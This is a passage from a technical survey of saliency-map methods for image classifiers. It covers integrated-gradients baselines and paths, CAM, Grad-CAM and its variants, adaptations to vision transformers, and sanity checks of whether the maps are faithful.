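Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternatives to a single-colour baseline on Inception V4, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One alternative gave each pixel the permitted value farthest from its real one, so that no pixel matched its baseline. But this baseline resembles a photographic negative, which still shows the object's outline and so hardly represents the object's absence.

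A blurred copy of the picture is closer to the everyday idea of missing information. However, this baseline favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours changes little when blurred. The middle of a large black area stays black, so it still gets almost no attribution. Random noise doesn't have this bias, but some of its pixels will match the picture by chance, leaving gaps in the map that differ from draw to draw. Averaging the maps from many draws evens out these gaps.

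Expected gradients averages over real pictures instead. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced it to remove the choice of a single baseline. The attribution is

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The average runs over baselines x′, usually drawn from the training images, and over values of α between 0 and 1. A program draws one baseline and one α at random for each sample, so it doesn't have to compute gradients along a whole path for every baseline. The attributions add up to the classifier's output for the image minus its average output for the baselines.

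Expected gradients can give credit to black pixels. Suppose a classifier scores the darkness of a one-pixel image as 1 − a, where a is the pixel's brightness. A black pixel then scores 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives that pixel 0, while expected gradients gives it 0.5 if the pixel's average brightness in the training images is 0.5.

Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients for the same number of samples. It also requires choosing a set of baselines instead of a single one. If the input and every baseline are scans from one hospital, with the same marker in the same place, the difference between them is always 0 there, so expected gradients assigns the marker zero attribution.

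Experiments have not shown that any one baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how far the class score fell. Training-image and uniform-noise baselines did better than most others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about the same, and only slightly better than a random map.

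In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) proposed searching for the input on which the classifier's probabilities are most evenly spread, meaning that its prediction is least certain, and using that input as the baseline. On a network for handwritten digits, this baseline scored 0.321 in Tan's removal test, compared with 0.272 for zeros, 0.250 for black and 0.131 for the farthest-value baseline. But the test filled the removed pixels with values from Tan's baseline, which may have raised its score.

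### Two networks that differ only in how they encode black

Even a baseline of zeros is ambiguous, because the shade that zero represents depends on the encoding. Tan rescaled the digit images to run from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white, so an image of zeros was dark grey.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this ambiguity into an argument against several methods. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b its bias. If a constant m is added to every picture, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels it exactly:

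w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Researchers trained a network on digits with black as 0 and white as 1, then made a second network for the same digits with black as −1 and white as 0. The first layer of the second network cancels the shift, so the later layers receive the same numbers and the outputs and gradients don't change. Both networks classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly, and their plain gradient maps were identical. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks.

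In the product example, subtracting 1 from each pixel makes the equivalent score (y₁ + 1)(y₂ + 1) and the white picture (0, 0). The white picture is then the same as the baseline of zeros, so both attributions fall from 1/2 to 0.

Kindermans and colleagues concluded that a reliable method should satisfy a further axiom, input invariance, which requires the map to stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect the model. The natural reply is that they should have shifted the baseline too. A baseline of zeros is black for the first network and white for the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different pictures. If the baseline shifts with the data, the attributions stay the same, because the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the gradients at every blend don't change.

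Their own experiment supports this. When they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, the baseline moved with the data and the maps matched. Tan later made this reply explicitly, writing that a fixed zero baseline "lacks fairness", and recovered the original map by shifting the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi state the general principle, affine scale invariance, for a simultaneous change to the picture, the baseline and the model.

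Kindermans and colleagues also found shifts that change the explanation even with a black baseline. They added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but with either a zero or a black baseline, integrated gradients now showed a cat in the explanation of a digit. The same reply applies, because in the old encoding the evenly black baseline corresponds to a black image containing a negative of the cat. The difference between the digit and that baseline therefore includes the cat. Adding the cat to the baseline as well removes it from the map.

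Tan reported that moving the baseline didn't restore the map after an uneven, cross-shaped shift. Integrated gradients can't be the cause, because affine scale invariance allows a different shift for every pixel. The adjusted network may not have been equivalent to the original. In a convolutional network, for example, a filter uses the same bias at every position, so it can't cancel a shift that varies across the image.

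On this reply, the method still works, but its users must keep track of how the program prepares its images. Anyone who controls that step, or forgets what it does, can change the map without changing any prediction. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat on a digit but might miss the same manipulation in audio or text.

### Noise from flat stretches and unnatural blends

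Integrated gradients was designed to handle outputs that have flattened out at the picture, but flat stretches along the path also cause problems. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output for the correct class against α and found that it rose at small values of α and then barely changed, so most of the blends come from a stretch where the output is nearly flat.

The output can stay flat along part of the path even when the gradients are large, because the pixels' contributions can cancel in the sum. Suppose two pixels brighten together from black to white, and their gradient entries are 3 and −3 over the second half of the path. The score stays constant there, but that half adds 1.5 to one pixel's attribution and −1.5 to the other's. Using more steps won't remove these values, because they are part of the exact integral.

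Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, computed separate maps for the part of the path before the output saturates and the part after it. The second map was much noisier, and the full map looked more like it than like the first, even though most of the change in output happened in the first part of the path.

One remedy is to use only the gradients from the part of the path where the output changes. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) shows an example in which the gradients at α = 0.02 alone produce a map that looks excellent. But the image at that point has only 2 per cent of the original's brightness, and classifiers rarely train on photographs that dark. Sarpong and Commey warn that a straight path from zero begins outside the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. The part of the path that gives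 the cleanest map is therefore where the network's behaviour is least representative of normal use. Expected gradients has a similar problem, because it blends two photographs into a double exposure, which is also unlike an ordinary photograph.

### Guided and coarse-to-fine paths

Kapishnikov and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, kept the baseline and changed the path. At each step, their program takes the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the picture and selects the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute gradients. It moves only those pixels towards their final values, then computes the gradients again. The researchers hoped that pixels with steep gradients would have smaller ones if they were moved later. Completeness still holds, but with a black baseline, black pixels still get no attribution because they start at their final values and never move.

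They compared the maps with human annotations of where the object or lesion was. The score is the chance that a random pixel inside the annotated area ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the table below, every method that needs a baseline uses a black image.

| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | Open Images photographs | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|
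| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The guided path must pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line. Without anchors, the method improved the results on photographs but scored below the edge detector on retinal images. Averaging plain integrated gradients over two random baselines instead of using a black one also had mixed results, raising its ImageNet score to 0.689 but lowering its retinal score to 0.791.

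These scores measure agreement with people, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, as the edge detector's results show. A second test shows the classifier only the highlighted regions and records its confidence. On this test, the unanchored version had a smaller lead over plain integrated gradients on ImageNet (0.516 against 0.499) and scored lower on Open Images (0.634 against 0.694). With 20 anchors, it scored higher than plain integrated gradients on both datasets.

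A path that depends on the gradients can also magnify small differences between baselines. Take the product x₁ × x₂ again, with both pixels white, and let the guided method move one pixel at a time from the baseline (0.01, 0). The gradient is 0 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second, so the method moves the first pixel all the way to white while the score stays at 0. The second pixel then gets all the credit. If the baseline is (0, 0.01) instead, the first pixel gets all the credit. Plain integrated gradients gives the two pixels nearly equal shares from either baseline.

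*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds the path using singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between the picture and the baseline as a sum of simple patterns, ranked by size. Large patterns usually hold broad shapes, and small ones hold texture and noise. The path adds the large patterns first, with some overlap, so the network receives a rough version of the object before the details.

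On ImageNet with a ResNet18 network, the spectral method scored 0.342 in a combined test that adds and removes pixels in order of attribution, compared with 0.251 for guided integrated gradients and 0.159 for the plain version. The spectral method took about 1.21 seconds per image, 16 per cent longer than plain integrated gradients. On photographs of pets with the same type of network, an older method whose path gradually sharpens a blurred picture scored highest at 0.546, followed by the spectral method at 0.521. The guided method did slightly worse than the plain one there (0.363 against 0.379). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering does not guarantee faithfulness and that the method still depends on a fixed baseline.

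They also write that changing only the path preserves all the axiomatic guarantees of integrated gradients. It does preserve completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, but not non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair the uniqueness theorem. A four-pixel image that is white except for the bottom-right pixel, which is black, shows the failure. Starting from a black baseline with the paper's settings, the bottom-right pixel brightens to about 0.41 as the larger pattern enters, then darkens again as the smaller pattern corrects it. If the score is the product of the two right-hand pixels, the black pixel gets an attribution of about −0.22 and the white pixel above it gets about 0.22, even though brightening either pixel never lowers the score. Plain integrated gradients gives both pixels 0.

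## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM: how they are computed and where they misplace credit

Class activation maps divide the class score among the cells of the last feature maps instead of among the pixels, so they need no baseline image or path. These feature maps keep the rough layout of the image, and the network computes the class scores from them in only a few steps. In some networks, those steps are simple enough that the score can be divided exactly.

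Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used this fact in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Their method requires a network that ends in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. The pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with the average of its cells, and the linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages.

### Dividing the score among locations

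Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a feature map, and wₖ the weight of feature map k for the class. The class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of addition doesn't matter, so the sum over locations can come first:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)]

The expression in square brackets is the class activation map. At each location, it sums the feature maps' activations, each multiplied by that feature map's weight for the class. The class score is the average of the map over all locations. A linear layer normally also adds a bias, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

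Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One responds to dogs' snouts and has a weight of 3 for "dog". The other responds to grass and has a weight of −1.

| Cell | Snout feature | Grass feature | Class activation map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

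The network computes the score from the averages as 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, which is also the average of the map. The map therefore divides the score exactly. Because the score is linear in the last feature maps, gradient times input, occlusion with zeros and integrated gradients from zero would all divide it the same way at this layer.

However, the division is exact only for the cells of the last layer. A program draws the heatmap by enlarging this small grid to the size of the picture, which assumes that each cell's activations come from the matching part of the picture.

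### Finding objects without location labels

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on the 2014 ImageNet localisation benchmark, where a guess is correct only if the class is right and the box is in the right place. They trained the networks on class labels alone. To get a box, they kept the part of the map above 20 per cent of its maximum and drew a rectangle around the largest connected area.

With five guesses per image, Zhou and colleagues' best network had an error rate of 42.9 per cent using class activation maps, which did better than the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The error fell to 37.1 per cent when the five guesses were a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. This was impressively close to the 34.2 per cent of AlexNet, an older network trained with location labels. But GoogLeNet, the network that Zhou and colleagues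 had modified, reached 26.7 per cent when trained with location labels.

Most popular networks of the time did not end in the two steps that class activation maps require, so the researchers had to remove layers and train the networks further. This raised VGG's classification error with one guess from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent and AlexNet's from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, although two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet's back down to 44.9 per cent. Also, a map from a modified network explains that network and may not apply to the original one.

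The pooling step also affects the maps. When the researchers replaced average pooling with max pooling, classification accuracy barely changed, but the localisation error on the validation images rose from 43.0 to 45.3 per cent. They think averaging encourages a network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, rather than only the most distinctive one, as taking the maximum does.

### Grad-CAM

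Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, removes the need to modify the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of the linear layer with averaged gradients, which a program can compute for almost any convolutional network. The procedure is:

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Run the classifier on the picture and save the feature maps Aₖ of that layer.
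2. Backpropagate the class score, before softmax, to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient entry for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradient entries of each feature map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Apply ReLU to the totals.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture by interpolation and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

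Before enlargement, the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ). Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is much faster than occlusion. Any other differentiable output, such as the probability of a caption, can replace the class score.

For a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the original class activation map. Raising one cell of feature map k by 1 raises the map's average by 1/Z and changes the score by wₖ/Z. Every gradient entry for that map therefore equals wₖ/Z, and so does their average. This makes the result the class activation map divided by Z, and the final rescaling removes that constant. In the dog example, the Grad-CAM weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the four cells get 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the class score of 2.

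This special case is common in practice. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks that end this way. In these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer divides the score exactly until ReLU removes the negative part. The argument doesn't hold for VGG and AlexNet because they have several fully connected layers after the last feature maps.

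### The original tests with people

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a version of the pixel gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. The product shows fine detail, such as a cat's stripes, but only where Grad-CAM is positive.

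One study tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. It used photographs that contained exactly two labelled categories of object, with maps for 90 pairs of image and category. Forty-three workers judged which of the two categories each map depicted, and each map received nine ratings. Workers were correct in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33 per cent with deconvolution, another pixel-level method, and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM gave people a modest advantage over chance.

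The other study asked 54 workers to compare VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet. Each worker saw one map from each network for the same picture, which both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. Ratings ranged from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could identify the better network from its maps, but they could largely do so without Grad-CAM.

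Neither study tested the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, and Guided Grad-CAM later failed a test in which researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones. Success at these tasks also does not establish that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter shows.

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues measured the rank correlation between several kinds of saliency map and occlusion maps on 2,510 images. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put all locations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, Guided Grad-CAM 0.261 and guided backpropagation 0.168. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods, though 0.254 is weak agreement. Original class activation maps scored only 0.208, even though they divide the class score exactly among locations at the last layer. Occlusion changes the pixels,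 and the effects spread through the whole network, so class activation maps and occlusion maps can disagree without either containing an error.

### What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight and applies it at every location, so it loses information whenever the network treats the same feature differently in different places.

Suppose a feature map has two locations, both with an activation of 4, and the score equals the activation at the first location. The gradient is (1, 0), because changing the second location has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by it, so its map is (2, 2), which gives half the credit to a location that the score doesn't depend on.

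Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to correct this. It leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ [∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)] × Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, this gives (1 × 4, 0 × 4) = (4, 0). Both maps add up to the score of 4, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Other activations and scores show further ways in which the two methods differ:

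| Score | Activations | Gradient | Grad-CAM before ReLU | HiResCAM before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(1) | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| A(1) | (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| A(1) − A(2) | (4, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (4, −1) |

In the middle row, the score is 0, yet Grad-CAM highlights the irrelevant location, and rescaling makes it the hottest point of the heatmap. In the bottom row, the score is 3, but the positive and negative gradients cancel, so Grad-CAM returns an empty map.

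Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer when only one fully connected layer follows it. In such a network, the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. HiResCAM therefore shows the terms that the network adds up. HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original CAM method give the same map if the network pools its feature maps before the fully connected layer.

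The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers. In those networks, HiResCAM is gradient times input, with feature maps as the input, so it has the same problem with flat gradients that motivated integrated gradients. Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient-based method that is consistently class-specific and highlights only the locations used by an arbitrary convolutional network.

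They removed the pooling step from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could produce different maps, then compared the two methods on everyday photographs. For one photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also raised the score for "potted plant". In this case, Grad-CAM's averaging hid the network's reliance on the background. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart and the body wall for a lung abnormality where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor looking at the Grad-CAM map could mistakenly conclude that the model had used the wrong organ.

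People nevertheless tend to prefer Grad-CAM's maps. Draelos and Carin showed workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs and collected five answers to each question, from 42 workers in total. For most classes, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53 per cent of answers rated Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the dog, against 26 per cent for HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8 against 29.1 per cent on the ResNet. HiResCAM is provably exact for these networks, so judging the methods by appearance or overlap would have favoured the less faithful one.

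### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Other researchers kept a single weight for each feature map but computed it differently. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) noticed that Grad-CAM favours features that occupy a large area. They wanted maps that cover whole objects and all the objects of a class.

Their example has three feature maps of 80 cells each. A cell is 1 where the feature is present and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 in the rest. The features cover 15, 4 and 2 cells, so Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The part of the object that covers two cells therefore appears less than a seventh as strongly as the part that covers 15, although each active cell has the same effect on the score.

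Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients and replaces the plain average of the others with a weighted sum:

weight of feature map k = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i, j) × ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

Y is the exponential of the class score, which the method uses because the coefficients cₖ(i, j) depend on second and third derivatives. In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the coefficient simplifies to 1/(2 + g × T), where g is the gradient of the class score at that cell and T is the sum of all activations in the feature map. Apart from a common factor, the three weights in the example become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The small features no longer fade away, but they are still weaker than the large one. The fading comes from averaging over the whole feature map. HiResCAM skips this averaging, so it would give every active cell exactly 1 without higher derivatives.

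Because Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients, it can also highlight locations that lower the score. For the score A(1) − A(2) with activations (4, 1), its map is proportional to (4, 1), which gives the second location positive credit. Covering the whole object may not be a sign that a map is faithful, since a network can recognise a dog from its face alone.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights each feature map without using gradients, by running the classifier on a masked picture. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the picture by it, which darkens everything except the places where the feature is active. It then compares the class score for the masked picture with a reference score. After repeating this for every feature map, it turns the results into weights with softmax and adds up the weighted feature maps.

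This avoids the problem of flat gradients, but a layer with 512 feature maps requires 512 runs of the classifier. As with occlusion, the result depends on what replaces the hidden areas. Since softmax produces only positive weights, a feature that counts against the class still adds a little to the map.

Comparing maps by eye does not settle which variant is best. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which introduces a rival method, describes Grad-CAM's maps in one set of examples as coarse and broad. In the same set, it describes Grad-CAM++'s maps as more compact but often highlighting the background, and Score-CAM's as spreading over large parts of the background. These descriptions assume that a good map covers the object, so they are judgments of plausibility.

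### Highlighting parts of the picture that the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested these methods on a modified VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows and 14 columns. In the fully connected layer that follows, they permanently set all the weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. As a result, nothing in the bottom 54 pixel rows of a picture 224 pixels high can affect the class scores. A faithful map should be blank in this strip, which is 24 per cent of the picture.

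After training on ImageNet, the network still classified 66.5 per cent of the validation images correctly on its first guess, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the block.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. They made one set by pasting together parts of two photographs and the other with an image generator prompted to show one animal stacked on top of another. They defined a map's strength as the square root of the sum of its squared values, and measured the strength inside the strip as a percentage of the strength of the whole map. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49%.

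| Method | How it weights a feature map | Same weight at every location? | Pasted photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | Yes | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | Yes | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Class score with the feature map as a mask | Yes | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each location | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

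Four other methods that use one weight per feature map scored between 20.8 and 55.8. The cause is the same as in the two-location example. The convolutional filters run over the whole picture, so the animal in the strip activates the same feature maps as the animal above it. Those maps get positive weights because their activations in the upper part raise the score, and the methods apply the same weights to the lower part.

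Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about untrained networks with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. They set the weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero and drew all the others at random. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every location where the picture isn't black, including the lower half. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the total at any location is negative about half the time. ReLU replaces these negative totals with zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem is about an average over many random networks, so the experiment is stronger evidence about trained ones.

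The blocked network is artificial, but ordinary fully connected layers also have different weights for different locations, so milder versions of the error can occur in any VGG-type network. The error can't occur at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, because average pooling gives each feature the same weight everywhere. Readers of a Grad-CAM map should therefore check whether the network ends with average pooling or with fully connected layers that weight locations differently.

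### Negative evidence, coarse grids and the choice of layer

Even when the score is divided exactly among locations, the finished heatmap leaves out the negative contributions. In the dog example, the two grass cells lower the score by 0.5 each. ReLU sets them to 0, the same value as the top right cell, which contains no features. A viewer can't tell evidence against the class from an absence of evidence, and the remaining values add up to 3 although the score is 2. Positive and negative evidence in the same cell can also cancel. A cell with a snout activation of 1 and a grass activation of 3 would get 3 − 3 = 0.

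Selvaraju and colleagues added ReLU to show only features that raise the class score. They reasoned that negative locations probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps were worse at locating objects without ReLU. This reasoning is stronger for locating a dog than for explaining why a classifier was unsure about one, because ReLU removes evidence against the class. That evidence is easy to recover by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them. The map then shows the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation.

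Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 also loses information, because the hottest point looks equally red whether it contributed a lot to the score or almost nothing. Heatmaps for two classes can therefore show which regions supported each class, but not which class had more support.

The heatmap's smooth outlines come from interpolation. For VGG-16, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16-pixel-wide square of a 224 by 224 image. An object smaller than that can produce a red patch, but the patch's shape does not show the object's shape. Zhou and colleagues found that finer grids improved localisation, so they removed several convolutional layers from some networks.

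Each cell also depends on a much larger area than the square it stands for, because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells of the layer before. In the blocked network, the top five rows of the last feature maps stand for roughly the top 39 per cent of the picture but draw on the top 76 per cent. HiResCAM's map was blank over the bottom 61 per cent, so it left out a wide band of the picture that could still affect the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues count this as a fault of HiResCAM, but the method correctly identified which cells the network used, and the map became wrong about pixels when the grid was enlarged.

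An earlier layer would give a finer grid and smaller areas, but it makes Grad-CAM worse. In the later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report that the maps deteriorate steadily towards the earlier layers, where features are more local and less tied to particular classes. The averaging probably does more harm there too. An edge detector responds all over a photograph, and Grad-CAM gives all its responses the same weight, even though the class score may depend on the edges of the dog but not on those of the fence behind it. HiResCAM avoids the averaging, but its proof applies only to the last convolutional layer.

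### Vision transformers

Transformers have no feature maps of the kind Grad-CAM requires. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens. Standard designs add a class token, which has no position in the picture. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with information from all the others. After the last of these layers, only the class token goes to the layer that computes the class scores.

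To use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, a researcher has to build substitutes for the feature maps. The usual approach treats each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as one feature and arranges that feature's values from the 196 patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid, which serves as its feature map. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025), for example, describes a version that takes the activations at the end of the last transformer layer, leaves out the class token, averages each feature's gradient over the patches, sums the feature maps weighted by those averages, and applies ReLU.

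Grad-CAM gives a blank map when applied to the final layer of a standard vision transformer. The classifier uses only the class token, which the patch tokens can't influence after the last attention step, so the gradient of the class score with respect to the patch tokens is zero. Grad-CAM can work at this layer only if the classifier uses the patch tokens directly, for example by averaging them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly blank maps from the final layer of a standard model.

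Moving to an earlier point in the network avoids the blank map but leaves many choices open. Wall and colleagues describe six places in each layer from which a program can take activations, including the tokens before attention, the attention values and the tokens after later processing steps. The weights can come from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token. Attention runs in parallel parts called heads, which a program can add up before or after ReLU.

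For one model and one photograph of a terrier, these options gave well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost like the reverse of the first kind. Layers in the middle of the network often produced more convincing maps than the last layer. A researcher who tries several versions and publishes the most convincing one could, even unintentionally, make almost any model appear to rely on the right part of the image.

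Published papers rarely give enough detail to rule this out. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or said whose adaptation they had followed, while 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks. The papers came from two major sources of conference papers and one journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

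A deeper problem with location in a vision transformer is that attention mixes information from the whole picture into every token. By the later layers, a token may hold information from patches far from its own. Arranging the tokens in a grid restores their original order but doesn't undo the mixing. In a convolutional network, each cell at least depends on a limited area around its position.

Grad-CAM can still work well on a transformer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a model that classifies breast scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The first test removed patches in order of attribution and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell, with lower scores being better. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. The second test started from an empty image and restored the highest-ranked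 patches first, with higher scores being better. Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and HiResCAM 0.583.

Draelos and Carin proved the opposite ranking for convolutional networks with one final layer, but their proof doesn't extend to transformers. Grad-CAM's advantage also depended on how Poolpol and colleagues removed the patches. The scores above come from blocking the patches inside the attention step. When they painted the patches black instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, HiResCAM 0.358 and the random order 0.355, which are too close to tell apart. The model classified only 57 per cent of the 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate models.

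## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

No one knows which pixels a real classifier relied on, so researchers can't check a saliency map against a correct answer. They test it indirectly by changing the model or the picture and seeing whether the map and the output respond as they should.

### Replacing the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that, at a minimum, a map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone erases that learning. They had reason to doubt that every map would, because an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to any classifier, produced output that looked strikingly like some saliency maps of the same photographs.

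Their parameter randomisation test works as follows:

1. Compute the map of a picture for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original one.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies this test to an Inception network that classifies photographs, randomised in 17 stages, and to small networks that classify images of digits and clothing. Another version of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

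In the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The tests used four measures of similarity between maps. Two were rank correlations, one computed with the signs of the attributions and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, spreads and covariance of two maps patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

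| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Fail |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The outlines remained, but the signs became unrelated to the original ones | Mixed |

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how the change in its maps is measured. By structural similarity (SSIM) on the Inception network, its maps were among those that changed least, along with the maps from the two methods that failed.

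A network trained on shuffled labels learned nothing about digits that applied to new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, and its Grad-CAM maps were more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit. The integrated gradients maps kept the digit's shape too, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

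### Why guided backpropagation draws edges

Even an untrained convolutional network responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which ReLUs around that pixel are active. In an evenly coloured area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient.

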